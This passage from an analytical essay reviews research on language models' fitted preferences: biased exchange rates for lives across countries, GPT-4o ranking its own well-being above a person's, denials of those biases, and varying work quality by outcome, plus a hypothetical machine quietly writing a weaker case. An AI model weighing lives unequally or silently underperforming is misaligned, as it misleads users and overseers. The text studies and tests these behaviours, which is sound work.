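| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 5% lower |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | 21% higher |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | 44% higher |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 31% lower |
| o3 | 0.36 | 42% higher |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.36 | 126% higher |

GPT-4o, from 2024, came closest to the human trade-off even though it was one of the worst at predicting choices. A researcher without human answers for comparison could not have known which of these models to trust.

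A welfare function depends on this kind of trade-off. In a formula that multiplies average welfare by N^β, β is the weight of population size relative to welfare, with both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose people hold the total view (β = 1) and a substitute exaggerates the relative weight of welfare by 126 per cent. The researcher would estimate β at 1/2.26, or 0.44, and conclude that people prefer 2 million lives at welfare 10 to 5 million at welfare 5, when they prefer the larger world. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked about people's own lives, so their results don't show how large the error would be for population size, or in which direction.

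A substitute that follows the majority also hides disagreement. If 70 per cent of people held the total view and 30 per cent the average view, such a model could give the total view's answer every time. To try to capture such differences, Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their attitudes to subjects such as risk and long life. The descriptions changed many of the model's choices but hardly improved its predictions. With the full description, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones.

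Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using models alongside human surveys, for example to find out which details are worth varying before paying for a large sample. Validating a model on population questions would require human answers that are not yet public. Caviola and colleagues published theirs in 2022, so a current model that reproduced them might only have memorized them.

### Biases in moral dilemmas

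Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared language models with Americans on realistic moral dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was worded the opposite way. The researchers traced these biases mainly to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

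Both biases would distort a fitted welfare function. A model with a strong lean towards "no" would answer "no" both when asked whether a government should adopt a policy that leads to 3 million more happy people and when asked whether the government should turn the policy down. A bias towards inaction, or leaving the world as it is, is harder to spot, because a model biased this way will often decline to create people, which gives the fitted function a high critical level.

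The order of the options also affects the answers. In the life-story study, the effect of order on GPT-5.4's direct answers was about five times as large as its effect on people's, and in the opposite direction. When the model reasoned first, the effect was 1.7 times as large as people's and in the same direction. Researchers can cancel out this bias by showing each pair in both orders. They can detect a lean towards "no" by asking every question in both a positive and a negative form.

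### Measuring what a model prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) treated a model's answers as its own rather than using the model as a stand-in for people. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

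The researchers then fitted a Thurstone model, the random utility model with normally distributed errors, and gave each outcome its own mean utility and error variance. They needed only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 outcomes because they used adaptive elicitation. After each round, they asked mainly about pairs with similar estimated utilities and about outcomes they had compared least often.

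The fitted utilities for GPT-4o correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of its choices on pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting. Random answers gave 50.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger models were more predictable than smaller ones, and their choices formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in about 2.5 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

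These tests show that the answers are not random, but many of the comparisons were easy. Almost any text about the world implies that a kayak is better than an asteroid strike, so a model could score well on such pairs without settled views on the hard ones.

On some hard pairs, models picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when no neutral answer is available. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Counting such answers as ties also made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

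A model that cannot compare two options might behave as if it were indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option would test for this. Someone who is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car, while someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose. The difference matters for populations because a utility function can represent ties but not a partial ordering.

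### How ten American lives came to equal one Japanese life

The most widely discussed result of *Utility Engineering* concerns exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. The exchange rate is the ratio between two numbers of lives that have equal utility. GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, lives in China above those in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The first version of *Utility Engineering* also compared religions, and there about ten Christian lives were equal to the life of one atheist.

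The logarithm makes these rates look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries. Multiplying the number of lives by ten then adds 0.5 × ln(10), or 1.15, to the utility, so if b is 1.15 higher for Japan, one Japanese life equals ten American ones. If a were 0.25, the same difference in b would make one Japanese life equal to a hundred American ones. The less a model responds to the number of lives, the more a small preference between countries inflates the exchange rate. In its comparison of named individuals' well-being, the first version of the paper labels one rate 6.4 × 10²¹, which is hard to interpret as a considered view.

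A logarithmic curve is also a strange way to value lives. If GPT-4o values gambles at their expected utility, this curve makes it indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1 person or 100, because ln(10) is halfway between ln(1) and ln(100). A respondent who cares only about the expected number of people saved would prefer the coin toss unless the certain option saved about 50 people. Human answers that barely respond to scale have the same weakness, and a machine that acted on this curve would give up many lives in large disasters to save a few in small ones.

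Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions didn't specify the state of the world. A model that already believed cancer had been cured might give a low utility to the news that "cancer has been cured". If a model assumes that people in one country are poorer or have worse medical care, its answers about saving lives there may partly reflect those assumptions. Even a model with equal regard for everyone's life could then produce an unequal exchange rate. Questions that specified each person's age, health and future welfare would help to separate a model's regard for people from its assumptions about their circumstances.

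### Retraining a model towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of citizens who consider a public issue together. They simulated the citizens with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each citizen had a randomly assigned political party and a profile based on US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income. Six citizens voted on each question.

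They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the citizens did. If p is the share of citizens who chose A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities for the two answers, the training minimised:

−p × ln P(A) − (1 − p) × ln P(B)

The first term in the training loss is smallest when P(A), the model's probability of choosing A, equals p, the share of citizens who choose A. If four of the six citizens choose A, for example, the model learns to choose it two-thirds of the time. A second term penalised changes to the model's internal processing of ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities.

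The smaller model agreed with the citizens' majority on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before the training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which ten citizens discussed each question before voting, agreement had risen from 41.7 to 79.6 per cent. The training also moved the model's political preferences away from the tight cluster that most of the other models formed.

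The test was easier than the figure of 90.6 per cent suggests, because the researchers drew the training and test questions from the same 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in an average of about 55 training questions, so the model mostly had to compare familiar outcomes in new pairs. No humans voted, so any mistakes the larger model made about Americans became part of the target. Mazeika and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that training can change how a model ranks outcomes, and the same method would work with a target based on real people's answers.

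### Whether the preferences predict anything else

The researcher Olli Järviniemi objected to how *Utility Engineering* described its exchange rates. Saying that GPT-4o is willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life suggests that it would recommend such a trade if asked for advice, which the experiment did not test. *Utility Engineering* itself reports that the model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly.

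One of the paper's authors replied to similar criticism that most people would worry about someone who said they hated people from a certain country, even without evidence that this person would harm anyone. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4o never said such a thing, and the preference appears only when someone fits curves to many forced choices. Still, the preference rankings hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them after long passages of software engineering work. They did change when the researchers told a model to answer as a particular politician. Utilities for simulated versions of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

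*Utility Engineering* also offers some evidence that models use their preferences outside forced choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the A-or-B format, though the museum question is still hypothetical.

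#### When a model may decline to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the results depend on forcing a choice. They used two methods to measure how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values mattered more. For what they call revealed preferences, they had the models choose what to do in 3,000 detailed dilemmas and inferred which values those choices favoured. These dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the comparison is between abstract questions and concrete ones.

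When the models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two resulting rankings of values varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and ignored those answers when ranking the values. For Llama 3.1 405B, this raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing the model to choose had evidently mixed its firm preferences with many weak ones that did little to predict its choices in the dilemmas.

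When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models declined nearly every time, which left too few choices to rank the values reliably, so the low correlations don't show that these models act against their stated values. A complete ranking of the values may exist only because the researcher required the models to choose.

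Telling models their own stated rankings before they faced the dilemmas brought a few models' choices closer to those rankings, but it made the match worse for many, including all the Claude models. A machine could therefore recite a welfare function, or have one in its instructions, and still not apply it to a concrete case.

Mahajan and colleagues asked about abstract values, not lives, so their results don't show what would happen to GPT-4o's exchange rates if it could answer that all lives count equally. Its denials when asked directly suggest that it might often choose that answer. If so, a rate of ten to one would describe how the model breaks ties when forced to choose, which would still matter if someone used the model in a system that didn't allow it to answer that lives count equally.

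#### When a preferred outcome depends on good work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder to bring about outcomes they strongly prefer, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, over outcomes involving religions, countries, animals and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, so newer models are at least as coherent by this measure as GPT-4o was.

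The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated text from Chinese into English. The instructions said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the model ranked this outcome highly, such as saving many people from a favoured group, and in the other it ranked the outcome low. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

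| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| Telling the model it is "world-class", or only "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. A larger gap in utility did not change the first result, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than having nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

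Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities do not measure desires that motivate a model, and that preferences which look dangerous in forced choices are not necessarily a safety concern. Their conclusion goes further than their evidence in one respect, because developers train models to do good work whatever the reward. A model might therefore have preferences that guide its decisions without affecting its effort. Similarly, a surgeon may operate equally well on all patients but still favour some when deciding who goes first.

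A study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which Zhou and Ackerman summarise, supports this distinction. The models' donation advice matched their preferences, and their preferences also showed in which requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. These results partly answer Järviniemi's objection by showing that forced choices can predict advice, but they don't show that a model would recommend trading lives at the fitted rates.

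Models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not because each model ranked them low. Learned refusals may therefore affect a model's work more than preferences that show up only in comparisons. The pattern could be different in the strongest models available at the time, which Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test.

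### Checking whether a machine has learned a welfare function

Suppose developers fit a welfare function with a critical level of 3 to people's answers and train a machine to use it. The retraining experiment shows that testing the machine on new questions of the same kind may prove little if it has already seen the same outcomes in other pairs. The developers therefore need to keep whole ranges of population size and welfare out of the training data. For example, they could train the machine on additions of people at welfare 1 and 5, then ask about adding 1 million people to a world of 2 million at welfare 10. If the new people are at welfare 2, the score falls from 14 to 13, and if they are at welfare 4, it rises to 15. A machine that has learned the formula will reject the first addition and accept the second.

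Asking about gambles can show whether a machine has learned the right curve. With welfare fixed at 10, this formula makes a world's value proportional to its population, so a coin toss between 1 million and 100 million people is as good as 50.5 million for certain. A machine that values the coin toss the same as a certain 10 million has learned a logarithmic curve, like the one that fitted GPT-4o's answers. Pairwise rankings cannot reveal this mistake, because both curves put the worlds in the same order.

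The questions should also let the model answer that two worlds are equally good or that it cannot compare them. If the critical level is exactly 3, the model should call an addition neutral only when the new people are at welfare 3. If the developers wanted a partial ordering, with a critical level anywhere between 0 and 3, the model should decline to rank additions of people whose welfare is in that range. Forcing it to choose one world would hide this difference and make it appear to have a precise critical level that nobody intended.

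Other tests should leave out the welfare scores and the language of population ethics. The developers could ask the machine for advice on a housing plan or a climate policy that would change how many people live and how well, or have it manage a simulated settlement, and see which options it picks. These tests are closer to how people would use the machine, and Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest that its answers could differ from those it gives to abstract questions. If they do, the developers will have to find out whether the machine failed to apply the formula or responded to something in the concrete case that the formula leaves out.

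Effort is a less useful measure of whether the machine has learned the function, since a good assistant should work equally well on any legitimate task. It is still worth checking whether the function affects effort when it shouldn't. For example, a user might ask the machine to write the best case for a settlement whose inhabitants would live at welfare 2, which the formula counts as a loss. The function would be affecting the machine's work improperly if the machine wrote a weaker case than it could have written for a settlement at welfare 4, without telling the user.
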